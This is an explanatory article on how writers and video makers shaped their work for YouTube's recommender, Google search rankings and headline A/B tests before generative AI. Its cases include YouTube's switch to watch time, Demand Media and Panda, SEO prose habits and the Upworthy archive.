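# How creators shaped online content for ranking algorithms before generative AI, and what that means for judging AI use

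## What does a ranking algorithm reward, and what can a creator change?

A creator makes an article, a video or a post. A platform, such as Google or YouTube, decides who sees it, and an audience clicks, reads, watches or leaves. The platform holds far more than any person could look through, so it uses a ranking algorithm, software that selects and ranks the items each person sees. Some ranking algorithms order search results. Others, called recommender systems, suggest items without a search, as YouTube's home page does. Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had spent over a decade building YouTube's recommendations, wrote for the company in 2021 that they accounted for more viewing on YouTube than either search or channel subscriptions.

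A high rank brings an audience, and an audience often brings money, so creators have long practised algorithmic optimisation, which means changing what they make, or how they present it, so that a ranking algorithm shows it to more people. The best-known kind is search engine optimisation (SEO), which targets search engines, above all Google. Some businesses, known as content farms, did little else, producing many cheap articles or videos and choosing each for its chance of ranking well. Much optimisation is more modest. A reporter moves a name people search for to the front of a headline, or a video maker picks a brighter thumbnail, the small still image that represents a video until someone clicks on it.

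People often judge the output of generative AI (software, such as a large language model, that produces text, images or video on request) against a human baseline, meaning human-made material used as the standard. Many of the people who made that material were already choosing subjects, titles and lengths with a ranking algorithm in mind, so the comparison depends on what material the baseline includes.

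A creator can change an item's subject, title, thumbnail, length, wording and pace, and how often they publish. The subject, title and thumbnail largely determine the click-through rate, the share of people who click on an item when a platform shows it to them. Wording, pace and length then affect whether the people who click stay. To measure the effect of a change, a publisher can run an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares their responses. Many news sites tested headlines this way.

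Wording directly affects a video's place in YouTube's search results, which are ranked partly by how well the title, description and content match the query. On the home page, YouTube tells creators, a new title or thumbnail may move a video up or down, but only because viewers respond to it differently. YouTube also tells creators that upload frequency matters less than they fear. Its analyses found no correlation between growth in views and the time between uploads, or between the length of a creator's break and the change in views. YouTube gives no figures for either finding, and a correlation across channels cannot show what would happen to a particular channel that uploaded less often.

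Some of what decides an item's reach is outside the creator's control. YouTube's *Search & discovery tips* lists worldwide interest in the topic, competition from other channels, and the season. A video with good figures can still lose impressions (an impression is one showing of an item to one person) because another creator's video did better that week.

### YouTube's switch from views to watch time

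Platforms choose what their ranking algorithms reward, and YouTube changed its choice in 2012. When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team put views above everything else and used machine learning to maximise clicks. Views climbed, but the engineers noticed that people often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones, as Goodrow recalled in Business Insider India's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a landed punch and find a man in his living room talking about the punch. The system counted each such click as a success, even when several in a row had left the viewer frustrated.

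YouTube announced its remedy in March 2012, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012). Watch time, the total time viewers spend watching, would become the leading signal for recommendations, though clicks would still count. YouTube warned creators that videos people clicked away from would lose views over time, and said it did not matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour. It made the switch on 15 March, and daily views fell by about 20% in one day.

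YouTube explained the reason most fully that August, writing that the old system had favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. Its example was "cleavage thumbnails". The new aim was longer viewing sessions, including the videos a person went on to watch after the current one. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It also said that more watching meant more revenue for its partners, and Goodrow adds that it gave YouTube more chances to show advertisements. Viewer satisfaction and revenue were both reasons to favour longer viewing, so the episode cannot show which mattered more to YouTube.

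Whether total viewing rose at once is less clear than YouTube's account suggests. The company said that time spent watching across the site had increased immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012), from May of that year, has total time falling along with views, and has views sliding since January, two months before the announced switch. YouTube and Softpedia do agree that people stayed longer with each video. Softpedia gives averages of 2.96 minutes in March 2011, 3.39 in January 2012 and 3.95 by May. (Business Insider India has the average going from one minute to four, which looks like a garbled version of a one-minute rise to about four.)

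If views had stayed 20% down, total viewing would be about 7% lower by Softpedia's January and May averages (0.8 × 3.95 ÷ 3.39 ≈ 0.93). Compared with March 2011, when, according to Softpedia, the view count was about the same as in May 2012, total viewing would be a third higher. So both sides of the disagreement could be right about different periods, but the published figures are too limited to be sure.

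Later in 2012 YouTube began to apply the same goal to search results.

### How the 2016 model scored a video

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, published four years later by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), is the clearest public description of a watch-time ranker. Their system used deep neural networks, which are layered models that learn patterns from examples, and worked in two stages.

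Candidate selection cut a library of millions of videos down to a few hundred for one viewer. The network turned each video the person had watched into a list of numbers and averaged those lists. It did the same for past searches, then added demographic and geographic information to produce one list of numbers for the viewer. The system then fetched the videos whose own lists were closest to the viewer's. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* reports that the engineers got the best results by training the model to predict the next thing a person watched, because people tend to watch a series in order. The engineers also had to correct a bias towards old videos, which arose because the model was trained on past behaviour while viewers preferred new uploads.

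Ranking then scored each of the few hundred candidates, using hundreds of facts about the video and the viewer's history with similar ones. The score was meant to stand for expected watch time: how many minutes, on average, YouTube could expect from showing this video to this person once. The method was a modified logistic regression. The ordinary kind, fed with clicks, learns the odds of a click, which is the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. Covington and colleagues weighted each clicked impression by the time the person then watched, and let each unclicked impression count once. With $N$ impressions, $k$ clicks and a watch time of $T_i$ after click $i$, the odds become

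$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k}$$

The odds equal total minutes watched divided by unclicked impressions. YouTube wanted total minutes divided by all impressions, $\sum_i T_i / N$. The odds are this value multiplied by $1/(1-k/N)$, which is close to 1 when few people click. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) puts YouTube's click-through rate at around 1%, and at that rate the odds overstate expected watch time by about 1%.

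Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 6 |
| Total minutes watched | 100 | 240 |
| Unclicked impressions | 900 | 960 |
| Odds (the score) | 100/900 = 0.11 | 240/960 = 0.25 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.10 | 0.24 |

A system that ranked by clicks would put A first by a wide margin. This one puts B first, with fewer than half as many clicks. (The real model predicted the score for each viewer from the features above; it did not simply look up past totals.)

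Minutes per impression equals click-through rate multiplied by minutes per click, so the title and thumbnail still matter a great deal. A's creator could match B by keeping viewers for 2.25 minutes instead of one, or by finding a thumbnail that drew far more clicks from people who stayed just as long. The shortcut in the formula slightly favors videos that draw many clicks. If A's viewers stayed 2.3 minutes, A would score 230/900, or 0.256, and pass B, although B would still get ten more minutes of viewing. This distortion nearly disappears at realistic click rates.

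Length is harder to dismiss, even though YouTube had told creators that a one-minute video and an hour-long one were equal. Unless people replay it, a one-minute video can earn at most a minute of watch time per click. YouTube now advises that relative watch time matters more for short videos and absolute watch time more for long ones.

### The search for a measure of satisfaction

YouTube had treated watch time as a sign that viewers were satisfied, but this proved unreliable. In 2021 Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal", citing his own late nights watching random videos. A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (2019, *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, measured by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In January 2019 YouTube presented this change as its answer to clickbait. Bergen and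 Shaw also reported a new internal metric, "quality watch time", which YouTube had adopted before deciding how to calculate it.

According to Goodrow's 2021 account, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so a model predicts their answers, and engineers check its predictions against real answers kept out of its training. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher whom Bergen and Shaw interviewed, saw a problem with relying on such feedback, because the loyal audience of an extremist channel will like its videos and rate them highly. YouTube has in effect accepted this criticism for news and information, where it adds human judgements of quality to viewers' feedback.

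Platforms commonly combine several of these predictions (will this person click, share, finish?) in a weighted sum and tune the weights by trial. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) replaces that hand-built sum on YouTube with a function that learns how to combine the predictions for long-term satisfaction. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) corrects satisfaction scores that are biased towards channels and genres a viewer already knows. In A/B tests on YouTube, the correction moved watch time towards unfamiliar videos, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly.

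It has become hard for creators to see what the algorithm rewards. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land that no single metric is a good indicator of value, and that the weights vary between people and devices. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like for more on a phone. He offered no data, and his interviewer also worked for YouTube. Still, the 2016 formula is best read as an example of a ranking rule, since nobody outside the company could use it now to calculate a video's rank.

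### Selection, adaptation and pay

When a platform changes its ranking goal, what people see can change through selection, in which the algorithm or a test picks different items from those already made. It can also change through adaptation, in which creators alter what they make in response to what the algorithm picked or the platform paid for. The one-day fall in March 2012 was almost entirely selection, since creators could not remake their back catalogues overnight. Adaptation followed within months, when some creators shortened their videos and others lengthened them. YouTube told both groups that this would not necessarily help. Selection is easy to mistake for adaptation. If misleading thumbnails fill a home page, the algorithm may be ranking them higher without creators having made more of them.

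One of the creators who telephoned Goodrow after the switch had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow calls misleading. Those videos made money while the algorithm rewarded clicks, but the change in ranking made his income collapse. He told Goodrow that he could not pay his mortgage and would have to go back to work.

A platform's pay rules, its conditions for earning advertising money, are separate from its ranking algorithm. To share in advertising revenue, YouTube has required a channel to have 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 public watch hours in twelve months or 10 million views in 90 days on Shorts, its short vertical videos. From February 2027, YouTube will require new applicants to have 8,000 hours or 20 million Shorts views.

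Pay rules and ranking rules often encourage the same changes, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. A channel would need 240,000 clicks to reach the 4,000-hour pay threshold with videos like A, which average one minute of viewing per click, but only 40,000 with videos like B, which average six. A creator who switched from A to B could have been trying to rank higher or to reach the threshold. The rules sometimes differ, as with Shorts, where time spent watching in the feed doesn't count toward the 4,000 hours however well a Short ranks.

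YouTube says that its recommender has no information about which videos earn money, but ranking and pay can still depend on the same measurements. Bergen and Shaw's unnamed sources said that YouTube's 2019 metrics helped to set both search results and creators' pay. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a public view from a video's first frame, but it still pays on a separate count of "engaged" views, so a creator's public total can rise with no change in earnings.

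## How did search engines change the way articles and blog posts were written?

A search engine sends people to a single page, so each article has to attract its own readers. Charles Pidgeon, an Oxford doctoral student who studies writing about the internet, traces the effects in an essay for the literary-studies journal Post45. The earliest use of "search engine optimization" he reports is from February 1997, by a firm called Multimedia Marketing Group. In 2003 Google launched AdSense, which pays websites to show ads that Google places. A page that drew visitors from search could now earn money on its own, and sites stuffed with keywords multiplied.

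Publishers also learned far more about their readers. Google Analytics and Google Webmaster Central, launched in 2005 and 2006, showed how visitors reached a site and what they did there. Print editors could rarely tell which article had sold an issue, but web editors could see how many views each article got and how many readers clicked on an advertisement or subscribed. Pidgeon thinks this information did a lot to break magazines and newspapers into separate articles, though he warns against reducing the change to one cause.

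In 2009 BBC News announced longer headlines, so that people using search engines could find its stories more easily. A short headline on a front page can rely on the photograph and text around it, but in search results it has to name the person or place itself, because searchers see little else and ranking algorithms compare its words with the query.

### How Demand Media chose its subjects

Some publishers picked subjects from search data before Demand Media, the best-known content farm, started in California in 2006. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) names About.com and Weblogs Inc., which employed large teams to answer common questions. Demand Media automated much of the choice of subjects. Its main site was eHow, a library of instructions for everyday tasks, and it also supplied articles to newspaper websites such as USA Today's. According to Poynter (2009),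 the company worked out how much revenue an article would bring in before anyone wrote it.

In a 2009 Wired article, Daniel Roth explained how Demand Media chose topics, in a passage that Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* reproduces. Software combined data on the terms people searched for, the prices advertisers would pay to appear beside those terms, and the number of web pages that already used them. That number mattered because an article that landed on the fifth page of Google's results was not worth commissioning. The software produced a short phrase such as "butterfly cake". A second program then found longer searches containing the same words, checked how much advertising similar titles had earned, and estimated the topic's "lifetime value", the total revenue Demand Media expected from it. Titles with "best" or "how to" did well and titles with "history of" did badly,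 so the data influenced the kind of article as well as its topic.

For WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*, Roth followed one title through the system. The software picked "cake" and "butterfly", a pair of words that advertisers paid well for and few pages covered, and matched them to a longer search, "cake decorating, butterfly, free, how to make". A proofreader earned eight cents for turning this into "How to Make Cake Decorating Butterflies", and another earned eight cents for changing it to "How to Make Butterflies for Cake Decorating". A freelance writer got $15 for the article and a copy editor got $2.50, bringing the total to $17.66.

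Byron Reese, who created the algorithm, told Roth that the company's most valuable topic was "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?" Advertisers bid $15 to $20 a click for "donate a car", and 17% of people clicked on an advertisement when they saw the word "car". At those rates, 100 readers would bring in $255 to $340 in advertising before Google took its share, and five to seven would cover the cost of a $17.66 article. Ordinary titles earned much less. Demand Media projected a return of $1.58 for every dollar it spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008, or about $28 for a $17.66 article.

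People still helped write the titles, but they had lost most of their say over subjects. Roth said that Demand Media's editors used to choose what freelancers wrote about, and that the algorithm's titles proved to be worth five times as much as the editors'. He gave no details of the comparison, so it's hard to know whether the editors had also been trying to maximize advertising revenue. An editor may knowingly commission an article that will bring in less advertising, such as a history of cake decorating.

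### What the freelancers wrote

By mid-2010 Demand Media had more than 10,000 freelancers and was publishing over 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. Writers chose from a list of titles. Nicholas Spangler, who spent forty hours working from the list for Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010), found around 270,000 topics on it most days, typically paying $3 to $15 each. The Canadian Journalism Foundation put the company's rate at three cents a word, when freelancers had long considered a dollar a word normal.

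Spangler's first article, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours and earned $15. He spoke to no doctors and relied largely on a study that a German drug company had sponsored. He soon began to look for easy titles and to skimp on research, and finished a piece on lawnmower recalls in about twenty minutes. He made $360 in all. (He calls this less than the minimum wage, but at New York's rate of $7.25 that would mean he worked about 50 hours.)

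One title Spangler picked was "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies". His first draft advised people to rent a pony. An editor sent it back because the title specified no ponies, then rejected a second draft that suggested yaks and camels. No one at the company had come up with the question, and no one could ask the person who typed it what they meant. Spangler and the editor still had to treat the phrase as a fixed assignment.

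Not everyone found the work so miserable. Demand Media put Spangler in touch with Hayley Harrison, who had left a bank to look after her son and had published around 7,000 pieces. She made $60 an hour when she pushed herself, and Spangler thought her articles were clearly better than his. He conceded that no newspaper could have served readers with such narrow questions, because no editor would have thought to assign the articles. Many of these topics would probably have had no article if no one had written a cheap one.

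### What Google's Panda change did

On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change to its ranking algorithm, later called Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Google wrote in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that it aimed to lower sites that copied others or added little, and to raise those with original research, reporting and analysis. The change began in the United States. Google had recently released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. It reported that Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains without using the blocking data, and called this strong independent confirmation. This is decent evidence, though people who install a tool for blocking sites are more bothered by bad ones than most users are.

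*Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (Weintraub, 2011) reported figures from the search-analysis firm Sistrix that showed no initial damage to eHow, while competitors such as Mahalo fell. In April Google (2011) extended the change to all its English-language users and began, in some cases, to use data on blocked sites. The new signals affected only about 2% of American queries, but this round hit eHow. By August Google had launched Panda in more languages, where it typically affected 6–9% of queries (*High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages*, Google, 2011).

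Reports of the damage to eHow vary because they measure different things. Sistrix's index of eHow's visibility in search results fell by 66%. Demand Media disputed a projection that eHow's traffic had fallen by two-thirds, and Search Engine Land's *Demand Media* noted that Sistrix had measured visibility, not traffic. The company reported a net 20% fall in visits from search engines, and Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost* reports a 12% fall in page views. These two figures are consistent, since Domain Name Wire reported from the company's 2010 share-offering documents that 60% of eHow's traffic came from Google, and a 20% loss on 60% of traffic is a 12% loss overall.

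Demand Media then changed what it published. It had removed weak articles from another of its sites, Livestrong.com, and found that Google sent more visitors to those that remained. CBS News' *Demand Media Hit by Google, Refocuses Content Strategy* reported that the company also planned to delete unreviewed user-submitted articles from eHow. It would commission longer features with original reporting, and offered up to $350 for some of them.

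Writers of cheap articles lost work. Freelancers told Mangalindan (2011), in *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?*, that Demand Media's daily assignments had fallen from tens of thousands to about 500, and sometimes to as few as 150. A former newspaper editor described getting up at midnight to refresh the page and claiming whatever title appeared, without looking at it.

Demand Media's revenue rose 28% to $324.9 million in 2011, and page views across its sites rose 26%, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views*. Part of that revenue came from registering internet domain names, but revenue from content and media rose even faster, by 37%. eHow's decline took longer to show. Its American visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Google made many other changes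 in those years, so Panda can't account for the whole fall.

Demand Media's response to Google's Panda update is one of the clearer cases of adaptation to a ranking algorithm, because the company explained its motive. In its annual report for 2011, *Form 10-K*, it told investors that it had begun changing how it produced and distributed content in response to Google's changes. After Google made it less profitable to publish thin articles in bulk, the company published fewer, longer ones. It still chose subjects from search data, and the same report describes software that analyses search queries to find commercially valuable titles.

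### What optimised prose looks like

Most people who wrote for search engines worked outside content farms. Mia Sato described their habits in "The Perfect Webpage", a January 2024 feature for The Verge that AI Pressroom reprinted as *How Google perfected the web*. Search demand often determines whether an article gets written. Catherine Cusick, who runs an advice site for self-employed people, aimed a page at "How to pay yourself from a single member LLC" because "How to pay myself LLC" had too much competition. A writer whom Sato calls E., who has no legal training, searches public records for nursing homes cited for neglect and writes about them for law firms' blogs, making sure to include the names that worried families will type into Google.

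Question subheadings are another sign of writing for search engines. They help readers scan a page, and Google also uses them to identify the page's topic. Sato found an article on gua sha, a massage technique, with the term in at least four subheadings, including "What is a gua sha" and one on how to use it. Sean Bromilow, a Canadian food writer, added "Are cucamelons a GMO?" to a page about cucamelons after Google began showing lists of related questions in its results. He also dropped the Canadian spelling "savoury" because more people search for "savory".

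Some of these pages matched a query closely but didn't answer it. Current Affairs' *How SEO Is Gentrifying the Internet* (2020) describes a search for whether cats can eat blueberries, which led to a nearly 850-word explainer on the pet-care site Rover.com. The explainer had a title that matched the search perfectly, a section that promised a direct answer and long quotations from a vet, but it never gave the answer. The Current Affairs article appeared two years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain this kind of padding.

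To see the effect of following this advice, Sato ran one of her own stories through Semrush, a popular SEO tool. It recommended a longer headline, flagged a six-sentence paragraph as too long and marked "invariably", "notoriety" and "modification" as too complex. She rewrote the story until the warnings disappeared, and found the result clinical and stiff. This was one story scored by one company's tool, without Google's involvement. The test shows what SEO advisers were telling writers to do, but Sato didn't test whether the rewritten story would have ranked higher.

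In March 2023 Nilay Patel of The Verge openly padded his guide to the best printer for Google. In three short paragraphs he told readers to buy a Brother laser printer. He then added what he described as 275 words from ChatGPT, explaining that Google "thinks you have to pad out articles" to show authority, and advised people not to read them. Pidgeon counted 309 words for people and 353 for the search engine, which makes the padding more than half of the article, though by Patel's figure it would be slightly less than half. A year later Patel complained that the guide had slid down Google's results, according to *Just Get a Brother* on Michael Tsai's blog. Patel's explanation, that he had failed to add "fake updates", is a guess, but the padding evidently hadn't been enough to keep the page where it was.

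### Google's reply

Google tells people to write for readers. Its spokesperson Jennifer Kutz told Sato that the company had long advised people to make helpful content, that many sites did well without much SEO, and that Google had been working for more than a year to show less material "created solely for search engines". She declined to discuss particular tactics because, she said, detailed guidance might make creators lose sight of their readers. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, often responds to SEO folk wisdom by pointing out that Google's guidelines don't recommend it.

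Google has a fair case. Panda demoted the kind of article that SEO advice encouraged, and some of the changes Google pushes for, such as faster pages and text descriptions of images, help readers. Google also has good reason to keep its ranking details secret, since anyone who knew them could exploit them. But its beginner's guide to SEO is nearly 9,000 words long, which suggests that writing well is not enough to rank. Useful pages also need to be found. As Sato told Marketplace's *Google search may be the most powerful arbiter of internet content* (2024), "if Google cannot see our work, there's really no point in making it".

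Google may well intend to reward writing for readers, but its ranking algorithm may do so imperfectly. Researchers can measure at least part of the gap between that aim and the results.

### What researchers found in product reviews

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study. The researchers collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" from Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They ran the searches first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Their main marker of commercial writing was the affiliate link, which earns the page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something.

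For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that applies a simple word-matching formula to a collection of 200 million popular web pages. They also measured 79 million English-language pages from that collection without using search.

| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that are reviews | Affiliate share ÷ review share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (via Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 0.54 |
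| Bing | 42% | 59% | 0.71 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 0.69 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Whole collection | 2.35% | 7% | 0.34 |

Much of the gap between 29% and 2.35% arises because people who search for the best headphones get reviews, and reviews carry affiliate links. The last column corrects for this, but only crudely, because some pages with affiliate links aren't reviews. On that measure Google is only a little above ChatNoir, while Bing and DuckDuckGo are well above it. The comparison doesn't show why ChatNoir found fewer reviews. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that it may be a worse search engine, or that SEO works on Google and Bing but has little effect on ChatNoir's formula, which nobody optimises for.

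Bevendorff and colleagues also compared pages at different ranks. Pages nearer the top were longer on average (a correlation of −0.98 between rank and length, where rank 1 is the best), had more headings relative to the amount of text, and carried more affiliate links (−0.99). These correlations look so strong because each of the 20 points is an average over all the pages at that rank, which smooths away differences between individual pages. The trend is very regular but, as they note, too shallow to predict where any particular page will rank.

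Higher-ranked pages also used more repetitive vocabulary, which the team treats as a sign of lower quality. One of their measures was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio tends to fall as any text gets longer, because writers run out of new words, so some of the apparent repetition may be due to length. The share of function words such as "the" and "of" is less affected by length, and it was more strongly related to rank. Contrary to the team's expectations, the headings of higher-ranked pages shared fewer keywords with the text below them. After reading some of the pages, the team suspects that top results had often become lists of products under generic headings, with a little filler for each.

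Google's updates reduced affiliate spam, but usually not for long. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages in Google's results dropped sharply after September 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023, but crept back up in between. In the last two data collections, Google seemed to have started ranking some affiliate pages lower, and the slope between rank and affiliate links became much flatter. Two of the researchers also classified the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 sites in Google's results, they classed one as an authentic review site, 14 as magazines, seven as review content farms and four as spam. The rest included shops and social media. They disagreed seven times about whether a site was a magazine or a content farm, which suggests that the two had become similar.

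Bevendorff and colleagues made only their first few collections before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they didn't test whether pages were AI-generated, so their study can't separate older SEO habits from the early use of AI. It also measures what search engines selected, and doesn't show that writers lengthened their reviews in order to rank. They cite an earlier estimate, by Lewandowski and colleagues, that at least 80% of web pages use SEO in some form. That figure comes from 41 measures that include SEO plugins, HTML features and loading speed, and a page can meet several of them without any change to its sentences. They also cite a user study of medical websites by Schultheiß and colleagues that is more relevant to prose, in which people saw less expertise in pages that were more heavily optimised.

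### Essayists who used the pressure and resisted it

SEO practitioners distinguish "whitehat" tactics, which Google permits, from "blackhat" tactics, which it forbids. Pidgeon thinks readers draw a similar line between clickbait and respectable essays, although both compete for views. He discusses Virginia Heffernan, Jia Tolentino and Roisin Kiberd, who worked for online publications and then published books of essays. He thinks they often open with something that grabs attention and spend the rest of the essay trying to go beyond it. Tolentino's 2019 essay on fans who beg celebrities to kill them starts with jokes about Lady Gaga and Harry Styles, then draws on Petrarch, John Donne, Freud and a dominatrix.

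He finds the resistance in how these essays show the way they were made. A search engine hides the work of finding things out. Kiberd's "Bland God", however, moves from Mark Zuckerberg's clothes to Philip K. Dick to the film *Paris Is Burning*, and could be read as the record of one person's search, including its accidents.

The argument is persuasive about online attention in general but weaker about search. A joke about Lady Gaga breaking someone's neck would spread well on Twitter, but it wouldn't match many queries, and Pidgeon tends to use "SEO" for both getting attention and ranking in search. A wandering essay also isn't necessarily a reaction to Google. As he points out, essayists have defined the form by its looseness for hundreds of years.

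Pidgeon also admits that software could imitate the style of a mind at work, and he relies more on the writer's public record. If ChatGPT wrote an essay in Kiberd's name and got her childhood wrong, her readers could check it against her biography. E. writes for law firms without a byline, so readers have no public record to check.

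## What did headline experiments find, and did they change headlines?

A writer who rewords a page for Google seldom learns whether the new wording helped, because the page's rank depends on so much else. Upworthy, an American website started in 2012, could find out by testing headlines on readers. Its staff looked for existing videos and stories online, wrote new headlines for them, and tested those headlines before choosing one. By the end of 2013, people were sharing its articles on Facebook more often than those of all the mainstream American media combined, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021).

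### How Upworthy tested a headline

Upworthy expected its staff to write at least 25 headlines for each story. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes the company's 2012 slides, which warned staff, "You WILL write some really stinky headlines." Writers and editors then picked the few they thought would do best and combined them with images into "packages". During a test, the website's software showed each visitor a randomly chosen package beside or below an article and counted how many people clicked on it. Editors watched the totals on a dashboard and stopped the test when they had seen enough. They usually kept the most-clicked package, but they could choose another or write new packages and start again.

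The tests therefore chose among headlines that people had written, and people had already discarded many others. Upworthy's database held 150,817 packages that ran in a test and 78,232 that never did. Some of the unused packages were drafts that writers hadn't submitted, and editors had rejected others.

Most tests were small. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) reports medians of 14,342 impressions, 201 clicks and four packages per test. Here is an invented test of about that size, in which 3,500 people see each headline.

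| Headline | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 51 | 1.46% |
| B | 3,500 | 42 | 1.20% |
| C | 3,500 | 57 | 1.63% |
| D | 3,500 | 46 | 1.31% |

C got 36% more clicks than B, but chance alone would typically produce a table like this if all four headlines had the same true click-through rate of 1.4%. Each would then get 49 clicks on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 ($\sqrt{3500 \times 0.014 \times 0.986}$), and the best and worst of the four would usually be about 14 clicks apart. Here they are 15 apart.

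A better headline can also lose. If C's true rate were 1.54%, a tenth higher than the others', it would still finish first slightly less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of telling 1.54% from 1.4% at the usual 5% significance level, a publisher would have to show each headline to about 116,000 people.

Upworthy didn't calculate in advance how many readers a test needed. Its editors could stop a test whenever they liked, which makes false winners more common, since people tend to stop when one headline is ahead by chance. The dashboard showed a figure called "significance", but this compared a package with earlier packages on the same pages, and the engineers kept changing the formula.

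A false winner does a publisher little harm in itself, because if four headlines are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the editor keeps. It becomes harmful if the editor decides that C won because it was phrased as a question and tells everyone to write questions. C's lead also overstates its quality, because its next 3,500 readers would click 49 times on average, not 57. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) describes the same problem outside news. It reports eight large replications of website changes that had earlier shown gains. All eight found much smaller effects. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

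### The archive and its fault

Thousands of tests together can reveal effects that no single test could. Matias and colleagues obtained Upworthy's records from Good Worldwide, which had merged with it in 2017, and published them as the Upworthy Research Archive. The archive covers 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, or about 39 a day. These experiments tested 150,817 versions, which were assigned to visitors 538,272,878 times. The records include each headline's wording, impressions and clicks, but no images or information about individual readers. Many tests varied the picture as well as the words, but *LOLA* (2024) counts 17,681 that compared headlines alone.

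Matias and colleagues first released a sample of 4,873 tests. Researchers had to submit an analysis plan for peer review before they could see the main set of 22,743. Someone who tries hundreds of word categories on one dataset will find a few that seem to work only by chance, and most of those will fail on a second, unseen dataset.

In 2023 outside researchers noticed that some tests had suspiciously unequal numbers of impressions across versions. Matias (2024) traced the problem to the period from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. The likely cause was Cloudflare, a service that stored copies of Upworthy's pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored a page with one headline and shown it to everybody until the copy expired, then done the same with the next headline. Morning readers might all have seen headline A and lunchtime readers headline B, so a difference in clicks could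 reflect the time of day. In a formal correction, Matias, Munger and colleagues reported that 7,004 tests, or 22%, were at risk.

Matias contacted the seven teams that had published causal findings from the archive. They repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. This is reassuring, though Matias points out that removing a few thousand tests is unlikely to overturn a result based on more than twenty-five thousand. It also makes sense, since when a stored page expired had nothing to do with whether a headline contained the word "awful". The missing tests matter more for studying how headlines changed over time, because the suspect months include Upworthy's peak in late 2013.

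### What the wording was worth

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) turned the main set into 24,333 pairs of headlines. Both headlines in a pair had run with the same article and image, but one had a higher click-through rate. They then fitted a model that uses eleven features, such as pronouns, emotional words and length, to predict which headline had the higher rate.

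Its coefficients imply that, with everything else equal, a headline with "I" or "my" would beat one without about 56% of the time. The figure was 55% for "he", "she" and similar pronouns, 54% for negative words and 53% for "a" or "an". Headlines with "we" or "our" won only 46% of the time. Longer headlines did slightly better. "You", "the", positive words and ease of reading made no clear difference.

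Using all eleven features, a model trained on the earlier sample picked the better headline 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 58.3% on the fifth of pairs that differed most. Some of the "better" headlines must have won by luck, as C did, which no model can predict. The features were also crude, since the team mostly checked whether words were present. Even so, Gligorić and colleagues cite a separate study of tests by many news publishers that likewise concluded that any particular way of writing headlines makes only a marginal difference.

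In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of emotional words by comparing 53,699 headlines in 12,448 tests. They estimated that one extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while a positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so a negative word would raise a 1% click-through rate to about 1.02%.

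Sad words increased clicks, fearful words reduced them, and angry words had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected both fear and anger to attract clicks. Earlier studies had linked anger and fear to sharing, so the team suggests that the stories people share in public may differ from those they read in private. Upworthy's tests measured only clicks on its own site, although its growth depended on readers sharing its stories.

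Single words explain only part of a headline's click rate, as one of the paper's examples shows. Upworthy tested four headlines on a story about a girl choosing between cartoon children. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" had a click rate of 0.83%. A headline in which the writer was "crushed" by the girl's choice got 1.10%, and one with the phrase "incredibly troubling" got 0.66%. All three of these headlines contain a negative word, yet the best had a click rate two-thirds higher than the worst. Part of that gap is probably chance.

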